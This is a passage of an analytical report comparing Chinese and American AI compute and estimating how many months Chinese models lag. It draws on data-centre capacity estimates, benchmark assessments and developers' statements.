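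Suppose a Chinese company has 200,000 H100e and uses 70% of them to serve users. If a fifth of the remaining 60,000 go to final training runs, those runs get an average of 12,000 H100e over the year. That is enough for 1.3 × 10^26 operations, or about five training runs the size of Kimi K3's. The shortage of chips would probably hurt the company's experiments more than its final training runs. OpenAI had roughly 870,000 H100e for research and training at the end of 2025, about 14 times the 60,000 in this example.

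### Horinger and Ulanqab

Huawei's campus in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest known sites in China with Chinese AI chips, in this case Huawei's 910B and 910C. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100e, based on company disclosures, the chips available, and satellite images of its buildings and cooling equipment. Epoch puts its cost at $6.4 billion.

Horinger grew from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August. Epoch expects it to reach 104,000 in late December and 141,000 in early 2028, when a building with Ascend 950s should open.

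If all its chips could work on one model at 30% utilisation, Horinger could do 1.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, nearly three times the estimated training compute of GPT-5. But Epoch AI puts its capacity at just 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest. That implies Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e, slightly more than all Chinese companies openly owned at the end of 2025. In August 2024, the world's largest site, Google's in Papillion, had 80,000 H100e. Horinger reached that size two years later. Epoch AI found that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

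DeepSeek is planning a site with about the same computing power. It intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. At the 8-bit speed given in Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, 160,000 chips equal about 81,000 H100e. They have as much memory bandwidth as 190,000 H100s.

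DeepSeek wants these chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them, although Huawei designed the 950DT for both. This may be because the 950DT is relatively weaker at training. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three 950DTs in inference but eight to ten in training. The 160,000 chips would therefore match roughly 50,000 GB300s for inference but fewer than 20,000 for training. DeepSeek had also failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips.

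DeepSeek's planned data centre may take years to fill. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* reports that a memory shortage could limit Huawei's 2026 output of 950DTs to the low hundreds of thousands, and that DeepSeek's order could take more than a year. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that the site, in Ulanqab, is planned to have about one gigawatt of power and to be partly operating in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed any of this.

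Meituan's cluster of more than 50,000 Chinese chips probably has much less computing power than Horinger, despite having nearly as many chips. Meituan disclosed that each chip had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out the 910C and the 950 series, and Cunningham thinks the chips were probably 910Bs or similar. Fifty thousand 910Bs equal about 17,500 H100e, which Cunningham estimates would have needed about 33 days to train LongCat-2.0.

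### How much single American developers use

Several American developers each use about as much compute as all Chinese companies openly own, or more. Epoch AI made these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 840,000 to 1.72 million |
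| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 610,000 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 620,000 | 550,000 to 700,000 |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100e. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies could use 2.8 million H100e in total, including smuggled and rented chips, and that compute also had to run surveillance and video recommendations.

Nobody has published comparable estimates for individual Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American companies so far. The best figure for DeepSeek comes from a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, in which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. These would equal 8,000 to 12,000 H100e, depending on the chip model. DeepSeek also uses an unknown number of Nvidia chips.

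### What Chinese developers say about scarcity

At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. He said OpenAI and others were putting huge amounts into next-generation research, while in China "we are stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand" (eWeek, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026).

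Other researchers at the conference put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful. He praised Chinese developers for getting so much out of so few GPUs, but thought they were unwilling to take risks on new approaches. A shortage of chips encourages that caution, since a failed experiment uses up compute that could have served customers.

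These speakers had reasons to emphasise the shortage, because it helps explain their companies' position and supports requests for money and chips. Outsiders can't easily check their claims, because developers disclose little about their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no information about the hardware used for at least 40% of top models. Among notable laboratories, only Zhipu (now Z.AI) had documented training on Huawei's Ascend chips.

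Meituan has disclosed more than most developers about how it trained its model, LongCat-2.0. It said memory was the main bottleneck, and described six ways it divided the work among chips. It also connected the chips in groups of up to 48 machines, which it said made pretraining about 30% faster. It did not publish its utilisation or the length of the run, which would show how efficiently the chips worked.

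### How they economise

The largest saving in compute comes from mixture-of-experts models. LongCat-2.0 uses only about 3% of its 1.6 trillion parameters at any moment. Training it would have taken 33 times as much compute if it had used them all. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but sends each token through only 16 of its 896 experts, so about 104 billion parameters are active.

American developers use the same method, so it doesn't by itself make up for having fewer chips. It also reduces computation more than memory use, because the chips still have to store every expert.

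Developers use 8-bit numbers because they take up half the memory of 16-bit ones and are faster to calculate with. DeepSeek trains its models in 8-bit floating-point numbers, a format that can represent both very large and very small values. Huawei's 910C chip doesn't support this format, so DeepSeek converts its models to 8-bit whole numbers to run them on that chip. Huawei's newer 950 series supports the floating-point format directly.

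Meituan also replaced some of LongCat's calculations with lookups by storing common patterns of tokens in a table with 135 billion parameters. The model processes only part of a long text at each step, and Meituan trained it to predict several tokens at once.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, also reduces the research a developer needs to do, because it can teach a model skills that another company used a lot of compute to develop. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing distillation attempts to Chinese laboratories. Nobody outside those laboratories knows how much distillation helped them.

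### How far behind are Chinese models?

The lag usually means the time since American models first reached the level of the best Chinese model. Epoch AI found that it has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. This estimate uses Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score and accounts for each test's difficulty.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a similar method. It assumes that the chance of a model solving a task is:

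chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then compares models by ability.

Adjusting for difficulty matters because models of different ability can get similar scores on easy tests. On one mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 100%. On a private CAISI test that involves rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

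How far Chinese models appear to lag also depends on the tests. On tests that DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro matched American models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, included private ones, and found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched an American model released only four months earlier.

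Kimi K3 came even closer on some measures. It tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text rankings of Arena, where users vote on models' answers, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The analyst scaling01 calculated that it trailed by only about a month and a half on the Artificial Analysis index, which heavily weights agents and short coding problems. But it lagged by about five months on Epoch's index, and it scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model on difficult research mathematics.

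K3 was also much weaker at cyberattacks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It failed to run its own code on the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best models succeeded in about 20.

| Measure | Chinese model | Lag in months |
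|---|---|---|
| General, CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| General, CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Epoch's index, scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The most recent overall estimate is six to seven months, from ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026).

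### Why is the lag only months?

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. To compare this with the lag, we can convert the ratio into time:

lag in months = 12 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in compute)

OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of OpenAI's compute is 24 months behind, and one with a tenth is 20 months behind. If progress depended only on compute, Chinese models would trail by much more than they do.

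Chinese developers can use more compute than Chinese companies openly own. About 14.4 million of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents (72%) are in the United States, while ChinaTalk's April estimate for China is 2.8 million. That ratio of about five to one converts to a lag of 14 months.

Following American developers probably explains most of the rest. Apart from distillation, Chinese developers can copy methods that American laboratories have already proved, buy similar training material more cheaply, and learn from published research and gossip. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American developers. The close match with the 14 months above is partly luck, since both figures are rough.

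Epoch's data support the idea that later developers need less compute. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index in January 2026, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had scored less than six months earlier, with about an eleventh of the estimated training compute. But general improvements in efficiency help every developer, so the reduction can't all be due to following American models.

The compute used in a final training run is also a poor guide to how good a model is. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used almost 90 times as much compute to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1, yet the two scored about the same. Chinese companies also have many skilled researchers. More than half of the world's top AI researchers studied in China as undergraduates, according to 80,000 Hours.

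Finally, the true lag may be longer than public tests suggest. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, warned in January that the gap might be widening because American companies keep their best models private. Anthropic's staff, for example, could use a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. Such delays could add a month or two to the lag, but they can't explain the difference between a lag of six months and one of 24.

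### Is the lag growing?

The lag probably shrank in the first half of 2026. Open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, trailed closed ones by an average of only four months on Epoch's index after January. Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the difference in test scores fell from 9% in May to 6% in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, put the difference at about 3%. A small difference in scores can still mean a lag of many months if the tests are easy.

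By late November, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months as American companies blocked distillation and the US government restricted rented chips.

The lag also changes a lot between releases. It grows by a month for every month that China releases nothing better, and a strong new model can cut it by several months at once. Kimi K3 was about five months behind in July. If no Chinese developer improved on it until Moonshot's next flagship, which might not arrive until mid-2027, the lag would reach around 16 months just before that release. Other Chinese developers will almost certainly release better models before then, but the example shows how far the lag could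 grow if releases became less frequent.

The evidence so far fits a picture in which Chinese models' lag has fluctuated around six or seven months, with no clear upward trend. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that tests have consistently put Chinese models behind over the past year, even as people kept saying they were catching up. The lag seems likely to grow in 2027 because Chinese developers stand to lose rented chips and easy access to American models' answers, and China's share of the world's compute is falling.

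### Serving users and running agents

Chinese developers seem able to meet much of today's demand for chatbots with few chips. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran its smaller V4 Flash model. Customers of its paid services probably use 3 to 10 trillion a day, and its free chatbot adds demand not included in that figure. The same chips could process only 3 to 5 trillion a day if they ran just the larger V4 Pro, so a chip shortage gives DeepSeek a reason to steer customers to the smaller model.

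The chip shortage hasn't made Chinese models expensive to use. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Companies outside China also run open Chinese models on their own chips, so Chinese data centres don't have to handle some of the demand.

Agents need much more compute than chatbots. An agent may work for hours on one task, reading files, running programs and checking the results, and each step uses more tokens. Kimi K3 also tends to need more reasoning than American models to reach an answer, according to scaling01, so each task takes up more of Moonshot's limited compute. Two countries with equally good models could get very different amounts of work out of them, because the one with more chips can run more copies, and run them faster.

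Compute also limits how many coding agents a laboratory can give its researchers. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, over one and a half times the estimated cost of the whole Horinger campus. A Chinese laboratory that needs most of its chips for customers can't give its researchers nearly as many agents. If agents speed up research, that laboratory will fall further behind even if its model is as good as its rivals'.
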